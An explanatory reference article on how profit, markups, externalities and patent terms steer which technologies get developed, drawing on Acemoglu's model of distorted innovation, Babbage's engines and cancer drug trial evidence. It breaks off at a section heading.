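# How capital and the pursuit of power shape which technologies get built, from medicines to advanced AI

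## What does it mean to say that money and power decide which technologies get built?

The claim that money and power decide which technologies get built is about the direction of innovation, which is the mix of technologies that research effort goes into. Economists distinguish this from the rate of innovation, which is the total amount of research people do. New technologies need capital, and the people who control it want something in return, which may be income or power over others. If this explains most of what gets built, some useful technologies are missing because nobody could use them to earn money or gain power, and some harmful ones exist because somebody could. People have made this argument about medicines, energy and factory machinery, and now make it about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time, which only a handful of companies can afford to train.

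The economist Acemoglu (2023) uses familiar products in *Distorted Innovation* to show why the direction of innovation matters. Antibiotics and dietary supplements both came out of new research and reached billions of people. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and more than $30 billion on supplements, although no well-established studies document that supplements work. The chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to synthetic fertiliser and the mass production of stronger explosives. Total research spending would not distinguish the good outcome from the bad one in either case.

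Many economists accept that governments should pay for more research but think markets direct it best, and they can cite a long list of failed government attempts to pick winners. Acemoglu, who has built a formal model of the question, argues that private firms are the best experimenters but that the prices they face can systematically push them in the wrong direction.

### Between an idea and a product

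The early twentieth-century economist Joseph Schumpeter used "invention" for the technical idea and "innovation" for its commercial introduction. Perez (2009) writes in *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* that far more is technically possible than is profitable and socially acceptable. The people who choose what to fund can also steer what researchers look into next.

Building a new technology takes money, skilled people, equipment, permission and time, and money buys much of the rest. Drawing on the innovation scholar Keith Pavitt, Dosi and Nelson (2009) explain in *Technical Change and Industrial Dynamics as Evolutionary Processes* that most of the spending goes on development and production engineering rather than research. Theory seldom predicts well enough how a device will behave in use, so somebody has to build and test prototypes and pilot plants. Much of the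 know-how is also tacit, meaning that the people who have it cannot fully write it down, so a funder without such people has to hire them or wait while others learn. New technology therefore costs a large sum before anything works, and much less for each use afterwards.

Charles Babbage's calculating engines are a well-known case of sound designs that were never fully built, even though the British Treasury funded the first. Babbage wanted a machine that would compute and typeset mathematical tables without human error. His first design, Difference Engine No. 1, called for 25,000 parts. The Treasury spent £17,500 on it, the price of 22 new steam locomotives, according to the Computer History Museum's *A Brief History*. Work stopped in 1833, when the toolmaker Joseph Clement quit in a dispute over compensation for moving his workshop. Babbage was left with only a demonstration piece, one seventh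 of the calculating section. His Analytical Engine, a general-purpose programmable machine, got no further than plans, and he never tried to build the leaner Difference Engine No. 2.

In 1985 the Science Museum in London set out to build Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2 from his drawings. Its engineers used modern methods but kept to the precision Babbage could have achieved. They finished the calculating section in 1991 and the printer in 2002, and the machine works. The Computer History Museum's *A Modern Sequel* concludes that limited precision had not held Babbage back, and that politics, economics and personalities probably mattered as much as technology. Raising the money was hard the second time too. Tech Monitor put the cost of the 1991 machine at £750,000. Computer companies provided two-thirds of that, though they presumably did not need the mathematical tables the machine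 was designed to produce.

### A rule for what a funder builds

A simple rule helps to keep the different reasons apart. It is this reference's own illustration, not a result from the literature. A funder builds a technology when

*p*(*aV* + *B*) > *K*

and only if the funder can raise *K*.

Here *K* is the up-front cost and *p* is the chance that the project succeeds. *V* is the social value, which is what the technology would be worth to everyone, including the funder. The funder captures only a share *a* of that value as income. This share is the technology's appropriability, and *aV* is the private return. *B* is the control benefit, which is the value the funder puts on the power over others that the technology would bring, apart from any income.

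Suppose success is certain (*p* = 1) and nobody cares about control (*B* = 0). Project A is worth 100 to society, and its developer can capture 5 per cent of that. Project B is worth 30, and its developer can capture 40 per cent. Each costs 8. Project A would return only 5 to its funder, so it isn't built. Project B would return 12, so it is. Society gains 22 after costs from Project B but misses the 92 it would have gained from Project A, even though nobody has made a mistake or acted in bad faith.

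If project A also gives its funder power over other people, and the funder values that power at 4, the return becomes 9. This is more than 8, so the funder builds it. The desire for power can therefore lead someone to build a useful technology that they would not have built for profit alone. It can also lead them to build a project with no social value, if they value the power at more than 8.

Being able to raise *K* is a separate condition. A developer who has 6 and can't find a lender won't build project B, even though it would be profitable. If project B has only an even chance of success, its expected return falls to 6 and it fails the test. A funder rich enough to back twenty such projects would be less exposed to bad luck, but would do no better on average.

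An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a product's price doesn't include. Smoke from a power station lowers *V* without changing the owner's income, so *a* can rise above 1. For example, a plant worth 10 to society after the damage may still earn its owner 15. If the damage outweighs all the benefits, *V* is negative and a share no longer makes sense, so the owner's income has to go into the rule directly. A markup is the difference between a product's price and the cost of making one more unit, as a fraction of that cost. A pill that costs 1 to make and sells for 3 has a markup of 200 per cent. A higher markup usually raises *a*, but it also lowers *V* somewhat because fewer people buy the pill.

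Mansfield, in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, gives some evidence of how far private and social returns diverge, with estimates for 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine. The private rate of return is what the investing firm earned. For the social rate, Mansfield's team in essence added up what buyers gained from lower prices and what the economy saved in resources, and compared the total with the investment. The median private rate was 25 per cent and the median social rate 56 per cent. In two follow-up studies of 20 innovations each, the medians were 36 per cent private and 70 per cent social in one, and 24 and 99 per cent in the other. These are rates of return, so dividing one by the other does not give *a*, but the median social rate is higher in all three samples.

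Imitation explains much of this. Across 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery, copying a product cost an average of about 65 per cent of what the original had cost, and rivals had imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. Firms estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of only 11 per cent, though by about 30 per cent in prescription drugs.

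A later paper by Mansfield, *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, adds two findings that bear on project A. A substantial number of the sampled innovations earned their firms little or lost them money, but society's return on these tended to be very high. The gap between social and private returns also seemed wider for more important innovations and for those that rivals could copy cheaply, though this second finding rests on about 20 cases, all of them old. Firms built everything in the sample, presumably because they hoped to earn more than they did, so it contains no project that a funder turned down.

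Mansfield also cautions that such arguments do not prove that firms do too little research. A few large firms that avoid competing on price may compete on new features instead, and overspend on them. Governments already subsidise research in many ways. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 1980 that competition can even make research go too fast. These are fair objections to a claim about the rate of innovation, but they weaken a claim about its direction much less. Project B comes ahead of project A because *a* differs between them, and it could differ just as much in an economy that spent the right total on research.

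### Three claims, and the rival explanations

The thesis contains three claims, and someone could accept any one of them without the others.

- The need for capital filters which visions anyone realises. Ideas with a low *a* or a very high *K* drop out, however much good they would do.
- The prospect of control adds a motive of its own. Some funders act on *B*, and this changes what they build.
- Markets and public institutions can correct both. This is the reply to the other two claims, and it deserves as much care as they do.

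The claim about control is the hardest to test because power often brings income later, and a funder who buys influence to earn from it is only pursuing *aV* indirectly. Good evidence would be a funder giving up income for control, or choosing between two equally profitable designs based on how much control each gave.

Several corrections are possible in this example. A patent that raised the developer's share of project A from 5 to 9 per cent would be enough to get it built, as would a grant that covered half of the cost of 8. A public agency that counted all of *V* would also build it. A law could remove *B* by forbidding the use that gave the funder its hold over people. But governments also have control benefits, sometimes larger than any company's, so the institution that corrects one distortion may introduce another.

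An idea can also stay on paper for three ordinary reasons: it does not work, nobody wants it, or something better came first. In the rule, *p* is near zero for an idea that does not work, and *V* is small for an idea that nobody wants. *V* is also small when something better came first, because it counts only the improvement over what people already have. (Mansfield's estimates likewise subtract the profits that an old product would have earned when a new one displaces it.) In each of these cases the funder is right to refuse. But an outsider sees only that an investor declined to spend 8, and cannot tell from that whether the project was A or one worth only 6 to the whole world.

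Babbage's engines show how hard the sorting can be even with good records. The museum's rebuild rules out the first explanation, at least for Difference Engine No. 2. Lack of demand is a much stronger candidate. Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine* recounts that George Airy, the Astronomer Royal and in effect the government's chief scientific adviser, consistently rejected the idea that the engines were useful. Babbage put this down to a grudge, but other experts also thought that the existing tables were accurate enough and that the machines could not justify their cost. The Swedish father and son Georg and Edvard Scheutz provided a rough market test when they completed difference engines in 1853 and 1859. The hoped-for savings never came, and according to the Computer History Museum both men died bankrupt. The London machine was also temperamental and lacked Babbage's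 safeguards against error, so this was not quite a trial of his own design. Still, the Treasury had paid for a decade and Babbage was independently wealthy, so "nobody would pay" is at best half of an explanation for the difference engines. The Analytical Engine may have a better claim to be a project A, since its principles turned out to be worth a great deal, but electronic engineers had to reinvent many of them a century later, mostly without knowing about Babbage's work.

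### Where the question comes from

John Hicks began the modern discussion in 1932 by arguing that when something producers need, such as labour, becomes expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. H. J. Habakkuk applied a similar idea to history in 1962, arguing that scarce skilled labour had pushed nineteenth-century American manufacturers towards machines. Peter Temin objected that interest rates were higher in America than in Britain, so capital must have been even more expensive. James and Skinner (1984) reconciled the two views in *The Resolution of the Labor Scarcity Paradox*. The British engineers who admired American machinery had singled out a few skilled trades, such as guns, clocks and nails, which together made up only 7 per cent of manufacturing output in 1849. In those trades, cheap natural resources made machines worth buying despite the interest rate, while American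 manufacturing as a whole was short of capital. Newer evidence from England also supports the basic idea. *Fighting for Growth* reports that employers adopted more labour-saving machines where the navy recruited heavily, while the adoption of other kinds of machine was only weakly linked to recruitment.

For Hicks and Habakkuk, prices steer invention without anybody intending it. Dosi (1982), in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories*, added a reason why invention may be slow to change direction. A technological paradigm, modelled on Thomas Kuhn's paradigms in science, is engineers' shared outlook on which problems matter and how to solve them. In Perez's example, everyone in the 1950s expected the next aeroplane to be bigger, much as everyone later expected the next microprocessor to be smaller and faster. Dosi and Yu (2018), in *Capabilities Accumulation and Development*,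 hold that the search for improvements stays on such narrow paths even when relative prices change significantly, which is hard to reconcile with Hicks. They allow that a lasting change in prices can tip the choice between rival paradigms, and that the effect is then likely to be irreversible. If so, funders have the most influence while the alternatives are still open, and much less once engineers have settled on one.

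## How do profits tilt research towards some technologies?

In the theory of directed technical change, the direction of innovation depends on what researchers can earn from each line of work. Economists who took up Hicks's idea in the 1960s simply assumed a rule for how technology responds to prices. Acemoglu and Michael Kiley published the first models with profit-seeking researchers at the end of the 1990s. *Distorted Innovation* extends that approach to examine whether the direction profit-seekers choose is best for society.

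### Two technologies and a fixed number of scientists

The model has two technologies that do similar jobs, such as prevention and cure in medicine, or clean and dirty energy. Each consists of a range of "machines", which could equally be drugs or engine designs, and a wider range means a more advanced technology. A fixed number of scientists invent the machines, so the model covers only how scientists divide between the two technologies, not the overall rate of innovation. A scientist who invents a machine owns it and sells it at a markup. The markup is limited because imitators could make the same machine at a somewhat higher cost. Scientists move to the technology that pays them more until both pay the same.

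A larger market attracts research because an inventor can sell more units. But when one side of the economy grows, its output gets cheaper, and buyers will pay less for the machines used there. Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily the economy can replace one side with the other. Strictly, it is the percentage change in the relative use of the two sides' labour when their relative wage changes by 1 per cent. Research follows the larger market if σ is above 1, but goes to the scarcer side if σ is below 1, because buyers then cannot easily do without it.

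Much of the evidence that research follows the larger market comes from medicine. Amy Finkelstein studied US policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, such as a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Acemoglu reports that clinical trials of these vaccines became 2.5 times as likely, but patents did not increase, perhaps because the underlying knowledge already existed. Acemoglu and Joshua Linn followed the baby-boom generation as it aged and needed different medicines. They found that a 1 per cent larger market was associated with 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs. Clemens (2013), in *The Effect of U.S. Health Insurance Expansions on Medical Innovation*, studied the years after the United States created Medicare and Medicaid, its public insurance programmes for older and poorer people. US patenting of medical equipment rose by 40 to 50 per cent relative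 both to other US patenting and to foreign patenting of medical equipment.

Farming seems to work the other way. After the Dust Bowl of the 1930s damaged soils in the American Midwest, agricultural research shifted towards the crops that had suffered most, which fits a σ below 1. Sometimes the profitable research is the kind that rescues whatever has become scarce, so "research follows the money" is too simple even within the theory.

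Input prices also influence which technologies get developed. Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins studied Sears, Roebuck catalogues from 1958 to 1993 and found that the air conditioners and water heaters for sale became more efficient when energy prices rose. They found no significant effect on the overall amount of technical change, so higher energy prices seem to have changed the direction of innovation more than its rate. Philippe Aghion and colleagues similarly found that higher fuel prices led to more patents on electric and hybrid vehicles and fewer on combustion engines.

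In the model, the extra profit from a higher markup usually outweighs the lost sales, so research moves towards the technology with the higher markup. There is little direct evidence for this, and Acemoglu knew of only one relevant study, on cancer trials. He also cites Yervoy, a melanoma drug that extends life by about four months and that Bristol Myers Squibb priced at $120,000 for four doses.

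### When one technology takes all the research

Past progress can make further progress in the same technology easier. The model measures this path dependence with a number δ (delta), which runs from 0 to just under 1. At 0, past advances in either technology help both equally. Near 1, they help almost only the technology in which they were made.

A lead then has two opposite effects. It makes the next discovery easier, which attracts scientists. It also makes the leading technology's output more plentiful and therefore cheaper, which lowers the profit on the next machine and sends scientists away. The price drops only a little if buyers readily switch over from the other technology, that is, if σ is high. Acemoglu's equations combine the two effects neatly. The relative reward for working on the leading technology is proportional to

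(size of the lead)^(*δ* − 1/*σ*)

where the size of the lead is the leader's range of machines divided by the other technology's range.

Suppose σ is 2, so 1/σ is 0.5. If δ is 0.2, doubling the lead multiplies the relative reward for working on the leading technology by 2^(−0.3), or about 0.81. Scientists then move to the lagging technology until the rewards are equal again. If δ is 0.7, doubling the lead multiplies the relative reward by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Each advance makes the leading technology more attractive, so every scientist ends up working on it and the other technology stops improving. The outcome changes at δ = 1/σ, where the exponent, δ − 1/σ, changes sign.

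Above the tipping point, the early lead largely decides which technology wins, and the winner can be the worse one. A benevolent planner would also put every scientist on a single technology here, but would pick the better of the two. This offers an explanation based on prices for the narrow paths that Dosi described. However, Acemoglu's main estimates all lie below the tipping point. His δ is 0.23 for automation (where the tipping point is 0.59), 0.07 for health (0.91) and 0.19 for energy (0.37). On these figures, both technologies keep attracting research in all three fields, though perhaps not in the right proportions.

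### The market's mix and the best mix

Let *n* be the range of machines in technology 2 divided by the range in technology 1. The market settles at a ratio *n*(market). Now imagine a planner who can reassign scientists, for instance through targeted research subsidies, but cannot change any prices. This planner would choose a ratio *n*(best). Acemoglu shows that, below the tipping point,

*n*(best) / *n*(market) = [ (*μ*₁/*μ*₂) × (1 + *μ*₂)/(1 + *μ*₁) × (1 − *τ*₂)/(1 − *τ*₁) ]^( *σ*/(1 − *δσ*) )

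The symbols mean the following.

- *μ*₁ and *μ*₂ (mu) are the markups on the machines of technologies 1 and 2.
- *τ*₁ and *τ*₂ (tau) are the externalities: the harm that a small advance in each technology does to others, as a fraction of what the advance adds to output. A benefit to others makes *τ* negative.
- *σ* is the elasticity of substitution and *δ* the degree of path dependence.

If the result is 1, the market has the mix right. A result below 1 means too much research on technology 2.

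If a machine costs 1 to make and sells for 1 + *μ*, where *μ* is the markup, then *μ*/(1 + *μ*) is the share of the price that is profit. The formula divides technology 1's profit share by technology 2's. An inventor responds to the profit share, while the planner cares about everything the machine adds, minus the harm. If both technologies have the same profit share and no externalities, the bracket equals 1 and the market produces the best mix, even if inventors keep little of the value. As with projects A and B, the distortion comes from differences between the technologies.

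Market size, input prices and the difficulty of the research do not appear in the formula because they affect the market's mix and the best mix in the same way and therefore cancel out. A scientist who leaves a hard problem for an easier one, or a small market for a larger one, is doing what the planner would want. So even in this theory of distorted innovation, markets respond correctly to most of the factors that influence them.

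The exponent magnifies any remaining distortion. It grows when buyers can switch easily (high *σ*) and when past progress counts for more (high *δ*), because scientists then react more strongly to a given difference in profit.

### The health estimate, step by step

For health, technology 1 is prevention and technology 2 is cure, which includes anything doctors use after a disease has begun. Acemoglu estimates markups of 0.46 for prevention and 1.70 for cure. In the main version, he assumes no externalities.

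1. The profit share of the price is 0.46/1.46 = 0.32 for prevention and 1.70/2.70 = 0.63 for cure.
2. The bracket is the first share divided by the second, which is about 0.50.
3. With *σ* = 1.10 and *δ* = 0.07, the exponent is 1.10/(1 − 0.077), or about 1.19.
4. Raising 0.50 to the power 1.19 gives about 0.44.

The published figure is 0.43, which differs slightly because of rounding. A second estimate, using ten-year instead of five-year periods, gives 0.45. The best ratio of curative to preventive technology is therefore less than half the market's. The patent data Acemoglu uses to calculate the welfare loss, listed in his *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation*, contain about 16 curative patents for every preventive one. The best ratio would be about 7 to 1, which would roughly double prevention's share of patents from 6 per cent. He puts the welfare loss at 5 to 6 per cent of health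 consumption.

Acemoglu also tries a version with equal markups and an externality instead. He collected 71 medical technologies for which other researchers had measured the gain in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. Preventive technologies yielded about 60 per cent more of these years per dollar than curative ones, including research costs. He treats cure's shortfall as an externality of 0.37, which gives a ratio of 0.58 to 0.59. The distortion of technology is smaller here, since 0.58 is closer to 1 than 0.43 is, although he calls it even larger. Only the estimated welfare loss is larger, at 17 to 18 per cent.

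### Automation and energy

For automation, Acemoglu uses patents from 66 countries between 1986 and 2015. Countries whose workforces were about to age, and which therefore faced a shortage of manual workers, shifted their patenting towards automation. He uses the size of this response to estimate *σ* and *δ*. The externality comes from workers who lose their jobs. Their next job pays about 15 per cent less on average, and he takes this as a sign that their old wage was higher than what their time was worth elsewhere. An employer who automates saves the full wage, but society saves only what the worker's time is worth elsewhere, so employers gain more from automating than society does.

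The energy estimate is based on car patents from 3,412 firms in 58 countries between 1986 and 2005, and on how these firms responded to fuel prices. The externality in this estimate is climate damage. Acemoglu starts from a worldwide cost of $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide and counts only the 14 per cent that falls on the United States, or about $26 per tonne. This equals 13 cents of harm for every dollar Americans spend on energy.

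| | Automation | Health | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology 2 / technology 1 | automation / other | cure / prevention | dirty / clean |
| What differs | externality of 0.07 | markups of 1.70 and 0.46 | externality of 0.13 |
| *σ* | 1.69 to 1.85 | 1.10 to 1.14 | 2.53 to 2.73 |
| *δ* | 0.23 to 0.24 | 0 to 0.07 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| Best ratio / market ratio | 0.79 to 0.82 | 0.43 to 0.45 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
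| Welfare loss | about 1% | 5 to 6% of health consumption | 2 to 3% |

The exponent can have a large effect. In the energy column, its five-year estimate is nearly 6, so a harm of 13 per cent leads to a gap of 56 per cent between the best ratio and the market's.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

Acemoglu calls this evidence suggestive and asks readers to treat it with "ample caution". That caution is justified, especially for some of the estimates.

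In the health case, he had no research data sorted into prevention and cure, so he estimated *σ* and *δ* from medical journal articles on 279 diseases, measuring how much research on a disease increases as its burden grows. These estimates may reveal little about how drug companies choose between a vaccine and a late-stage treatment. The markups have problems too. The *Online Appendices for Distorted Innovation* count every listed company that mainly provides outpatient care as preventive, including doctors' practices and home health services, although much of their work is treating sick people. The life-year comparison leaves out vaccination drives, information campaigns and screening, which are a large part of what most people mean by prevention. Still, four ways of measuring markups all give a ratio between 0.43 and 0.55 in the main specifications. Other statistical choices lower it to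 as little as 0.11, and none brings it near 1. The direction of the health result seems more reliable than its size, provided that the companies are sorted roughly correctly.

The automation estimate has a worse problem, which is that it appears to mix fractions with percentage points. To get an externality of 0.07, Acemoglu multiplies four numbers: 0.15 for the wage loss, 1/0.63 (where 0.63 is the share of the population in work), 0.39 for the fall in that share for each extra robot per thousand workers, and 0.73 for the stock of robots. But 0.63 is a fraction, and 0.39 only makes sense in percentage points. As a fraction, it would mean that one extra robot per thousand workers cuts the share of people in work from 63 to 24 per cent. Converting 0.39 percentage points to a fraction (0.0039) reduces the externality to about 0.0007 and raises the ratio from 0.82 to above 0.99. Unless there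 is a step that the appendix does not show, the automation case contains almost no distortion of this kind, though there may be other reasons to think that firms automate too much.

Energy is the strongest of the three cases because researchers have measured the harm independently and extensively. It also has a mismatch, since *σ* and *δ* come from car patents while the harm covers all energy use. Counting only American damage affects the result far more. With worldwide damage, the externality is 0.94, and the planner would abandon almost all research on fossil fuels.

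The welfare losses are less reliable than the ratios. Acemoglu estimates them with a first-order approximation, which ignores how the benefit of moving scientists shrinks as the mix gets closer to the best one. This probably overstates the loss by a factor of about two when distortions are modest, and it makes the estimates unusable when distortions are large. With worldwide climate damage, the published table gives a gain of 13.74 on a scale where 0.01 stands for 1 per cent of consumption. Taken literally, that would mean multiplying consumption by about 900,000.

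### Do markets choose directions well?

The British science writer Matt Ridley thinks governments should not steer innovation at all. In a lecture published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (2019), he points out that inventors in at least seven countries produced or patented light bulbs around the same time as Thomas Edison. The light bulb grew out of the accumulated knowledge of the day and was bound to be invented. Ridley concludes that innovation draws on knowledge scattered among many people, so governments do better to remove obstacles than to choose directions. When they do choose, he told Cater in *The Science of Innovation*, they often pick losers because they fund whoever has influence with them.

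The economist Arthur Diamond also argues, in the IMF's *Economics Agitator Mariana Mazzucato* (2020), that officials are less immersed in a problem than an entrepreneur is and cannot follow a hunch. In *Quotation of the Day* (2019), the blogger DBx worries that once officials can direct resources, companies start to compete for the officials' favour instead of for customers.

Acemoglu accepts much of this. He cites studies finding that the US Defense Department's traditional research contracts became less effective over time, while contracts that gave researchers more freedom to propose ideas did better. He also cites evidence that recent Chinese industrial policy has not raised companies' productivity. The successes he finds convincing, in South Korea and Finland, came from support for broad sectors such as heavy industry and chemicals.

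His middle position is that governments should correct the rewards firms face, but only where someone can measure the distortion. He names five possible distortions: externalities, markups, inequality, failures to coordinate on a better technology, and fashions among researchers, which he suspects include AI's focus on automation. He bases his argument only on externalities and markups, because a government can in principle measure them without knowing which invention will succeed.

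A carbon price is a good answer to Ridley's point about scattered knowledge, because a government needs to know very little about batteries to set one, and inventors can still follow their hunches. The light bulb doesn't support his argument much either. Many people worked on it at once because they could all see a use for it and a way to sell it, as directed technical change would predict. The example cannot show what happens to a useful invention that nobody could sell at a profit.

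Acemoglu's answer is weaker for markups. He argues that people could measure the distortions and agree on them, yet he calls his own markup figures "simply suggestive", and he gave up on estimating markups in energy because too few companies specialise in clean technology. A government that subsidised research according to such figures would have to decide which companies count as preventive, and every company would have a reason to lobby over that decision. Acemoglu grants that past industrial policy often became corrupt. He also grants that intervening could cost more than leaving the direction of research distorted, and says that only measurement can settle this. On his present numbers, the case for correcting the market is strong for carbon, plausible for medicine and almost nonexistent for automation.

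### What the model leaves out

The model has a single representative household, so nobody in it is too poor to buy what they need. In reality, a market can be small because few people want a product or because those who want it have little money, and it is clearly right for scientists to work on something else only in the first case. Acemoglu reports, for example, that medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. He also cites an estimate by Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry that world farm output could be about 58 per cent higher if crop research were better suited to conditions in poorer countries, where the main pests differ from those in the United States and Europe.

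The model also has no minimum scale of investment, like the up-front cost *K* in the rule for what a funder builds. A few scientists can always make a small advance in the less profitable technology, so below the tipping point it gets some research, though too little. Clinical trials and chip factories cannot operate on such a small scale. With a large *K*, the same difference in profit could leave a technology with no research at all.

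Finally, everyone in the model wants only income, so it leaves out the control benefit *B*. The paper comes closest in a footnote on "defensive innovations", which established companies develop to stop rivals from taking their market share. Acemoglu treats these as another externality. His estimates therefore can't show whether funders pay for power over others, and they would miss any distortion that results.

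## How can anyone know that a useful technology is missing for lack of profit?

A project that nobody started has no trial results, accounts or sales figures. Someone who believes that a useful technology is missing because it would be unprofitable has to argue from its absence, and must first rule out ordinary explanations such as technical failure or weak demand.

It would help to have a list of possible projects, whether or not anyone pursued them, and something that changed the profit from some of them without changing the science or the demand. Cancer research comes close to offering both. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, used it to look for drugs that companies would have developed if clinical trials had been shorter.

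### Cancer drugs and the patent clock

In the five years before the study, US regulators approved eight new lung cancer drugs, all for the most advanced form of the disease. One of them, Avastin, extended patients' survival from 10.3 months to 12.3. Regulators had never approved a drug to prevent lung cancer, and had approved only six to prevent cancer of any kind.

Doctors classify cancers by the organ where they began and how far they have spread. Each combination is a group of patients for whom somebody could develop a drug, whether or not anybody has tried. Trials take longer for some groups than for others, because the US regulator usually wants evidence that a cancer drug lengthens life, and a trial can show this quickly only when patients die quickly. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. The trial of a treatment for cancer that had spread to other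 parts of the body took 3 years, and a private company paid for it. The trial of a treatment for cancer still confined to the prostate took 18 years, and the US government's National Cancer Institute paid for it.

A US patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies almost always file before human trials begin, because a rival might otherwise file first. Each year of trials leaves one less year of protected sales. Ignoring other delays, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years and an 18-year trial leaves 2. A 1984 law gives some companies back half a year for each year of trials, up to a total of five years, so the drug with the 18-year trial would still get only seven.

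Delay makes a drug less valuable to society too, so a preference for quick projects is not a distortion in itself. The distortion arises because delay reduces the company's reward faster than it reduces the social value. In a simple version of the model, in which companies are no more impatient than society, the company has a monopoly for this share of the drug's useful life:

1 − *d*^(20 − *t*)

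Here *t* is the number of years from invention to first sale, and *d* is the weight on each year relative to the one before. *d* is below 1 because people prefer benefits sooner and something better may replace the drug. If *d* is 0.95, the share is 58 per cent for a drug that takes 3 years and 10 per cent for one that takes 18. The slower drug therefore has a much lower *a* in the rule for what a funder builds. Companies may also be more impatient than society, which economists call short-termism, and this would widen the gap.

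In Acemoglu's health estimate, the neglect of prevention comes from differences in markups. The limited term of patents would produce a similar bias against prevention even if every drug had the same markup.

Budish and colleagues tested whether research is skewed this way by counting the trials in a National Cancer Institute registry from 1973 to 2011 and matching them to survival records.

| Stage | Five-year survival | Trials |
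|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (the cancer has come back) | poor | 17,679 |
| Metastatic (spread to distant organs) | about 10% | 11,923 |
| Regional (spread nearby) | about 50% | 10,404 |
| Localised (still in one place) | about 70% | 6,083 |
| In situ (has not yet invaded nearby tissue) | excellent | 152 |
| Prevention | does not apply | 523 |

The in situ figure is less striking than it looks, since the category matters for only a few cancers. Counting trials also ignores their size. But across 201 combinations of cancer and stage, a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher went with 8.7 per cent fewer trials, or about 11 per cent fewer after adjusting for the number of patients. The pattern also holds when metastatic cancers are excluded, so a focus on treating dying patients doesn't fully explain it. A later review, *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast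 Cancers*, found that two-thirds of the trials it covered were for palliative treatment and that industry funded three-quarters.

### What blood cancers reveal

Hard biology or weak demand could still explain why a drug is missing. Leukaemias and lymphomas help test these explanations because doctors can track these blood cancers through blood cell counts and related measures of bone marrow. Regulators accept these measures as surrogate endpoints, which stand in for survival as evidence that a drug works. With a good surrogate, a trial on patients who will live for many years need take no longer than one on patients who will soon die. In a sample of drug approvals, 92 per cent of those for blood cancers relied on surrogates, against 53 per cent for other cancers.

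Among blood cancers, trials did not become scarcer as survival improved. If biology or demand explained why they did in other cancers, blood cancers should show the same decline. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112 per cent more trials than other cancers.

Blood cancers had extra trials for patients with better prospects, for whom a surrogate endpoint saves years. Among the deadliest cancers, where trials are short anyway and a surrogate saves little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the rest. If blood cancers drew more research simply because they are easier to study, they should have had extra trials at every survival rate.

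A difference that grows as survival improves is harder to rule out. The role of surgery may be one such difference, because surgeons can often remove a small solid tumour, leaving less for a drug to do, but they cannot remove a leukaemia. Budish and colleagues adjust for the years of life lost to each cancer. This should capture part of the effect, since patients lose few years of life to a cancer that surgery cures, but it may not capture all of it.

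The blood cancers can't show that companies react *too* strongly to delay, because society would also want more trials if trials were shorter. To test for an excessive reaction, the study compares private with public funding. Where the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6 per cent fewer publicly funded trials and about 13 per cent fewer privately funded ones. The private effect is therefore about 50 per cent larger than the public one. (The paper gives about 35 per cent because it divides the difference by the private figure instead of the public one.) Public bodies funded essentially all of the roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted more than 20 years.

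Public funders are an imperfect stand-in for society. The comparison exaggerates the distortion if they deliberately fill the gaps that companies leave, and understates it if they mostly test new uses of drugs that companies have already developed. The registry also names a sponsor for only about half of the trials.

The histories of the six approved drugs for preventing cancer support the same conclusion. Public money paid for the key trials of two, including tamoxifen for breast cancer. The other four relied on surrogates, such as infection with the human papillomavirus for the cervical cancer vaccines. So no company had developed a cancer preventive without either a surrogate or publicly funded trials.

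This is good evidence that slow trials keep useful drugs off the market, and fairly good evidence that companies mind the delay more than society should. The study cannot separate the effect of the patent clock from that of short-termism. This matters for the remedy, because starting the clock when a drug goes on sale would remove only the first problem. Neither problem implies misconduct. Drug Discovery News quotes Heidi Williams, one of the economists, as saying that the finding "doesn't mean that the private firms are doing anything wrong", given their incentives.

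### The life-years at stake

Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for all kinds of blood cancer, but among other cancers it improved mainly for the deadliest. Budish and colleagues use this difference to estimate the harm done by slow trials.

1. They predict how other cancers would have fared if their survival had improved as much as that of blood cancers with the same starting rate. On average, five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher.
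2. In their data, going from 0 to 100 per cent five-year survival corresponds to 8.1 more years of life. The average gain is therefore 8.1 × 0.132, or about 1.07 years per patient.
3. They repeat this for each cancer and stage and multiply by the number of Americans diagnosed in 2003. The total is about 890,000 lost years of life.
4. At $100,000 per year of life, the loss is $89 billion for a single year's patients.

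The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $7 billion to $172 billion, and it assumes that the comparison with blood cancers is fair. According to the paper, the $89 billion does not measure the size of the distortion, because shorter trials would have brought drugs to patients sooner even if companies had weighed delay exactly as society does.

The estimate also depends on surrogates that work. Levels of a protein called PSA rise with prostate cancer, for example, but a drug that lowers PSA doesn't necessarily help patients live longer. A bad surrogate would lead to more trials without helping more patients survive. The survival gains suggest that blood counts worked well as a surrogate up to 2003, but some researchers think surrogates are now overused. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating anticancer therapies in haematological cancers* reports with concern that only 12 per cent of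 the blood cancer trials it reviewed had overall survival as their main outcome, against 35 per cent for solid tumours. Yet abandoning surrogates would delay results, and the delay would grow as medicine improves. In AACR's *Looking Beyond Overall Survival*, the oncologist Lillian Siu says that survival results may now take many years.

A company that finds a good surrogate also captures only a small share of its value. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded for decades, identified high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol as critical risk factors for heart disease. Companies could then win approval for beta-blockers by showing that they lowered blood pressure, and for statins by showing that they lowered LDL cholesterol. A company that had paid for the Framingham study would have helped its competitors about as much as itself.

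### When an early lead keeps rivals on paper

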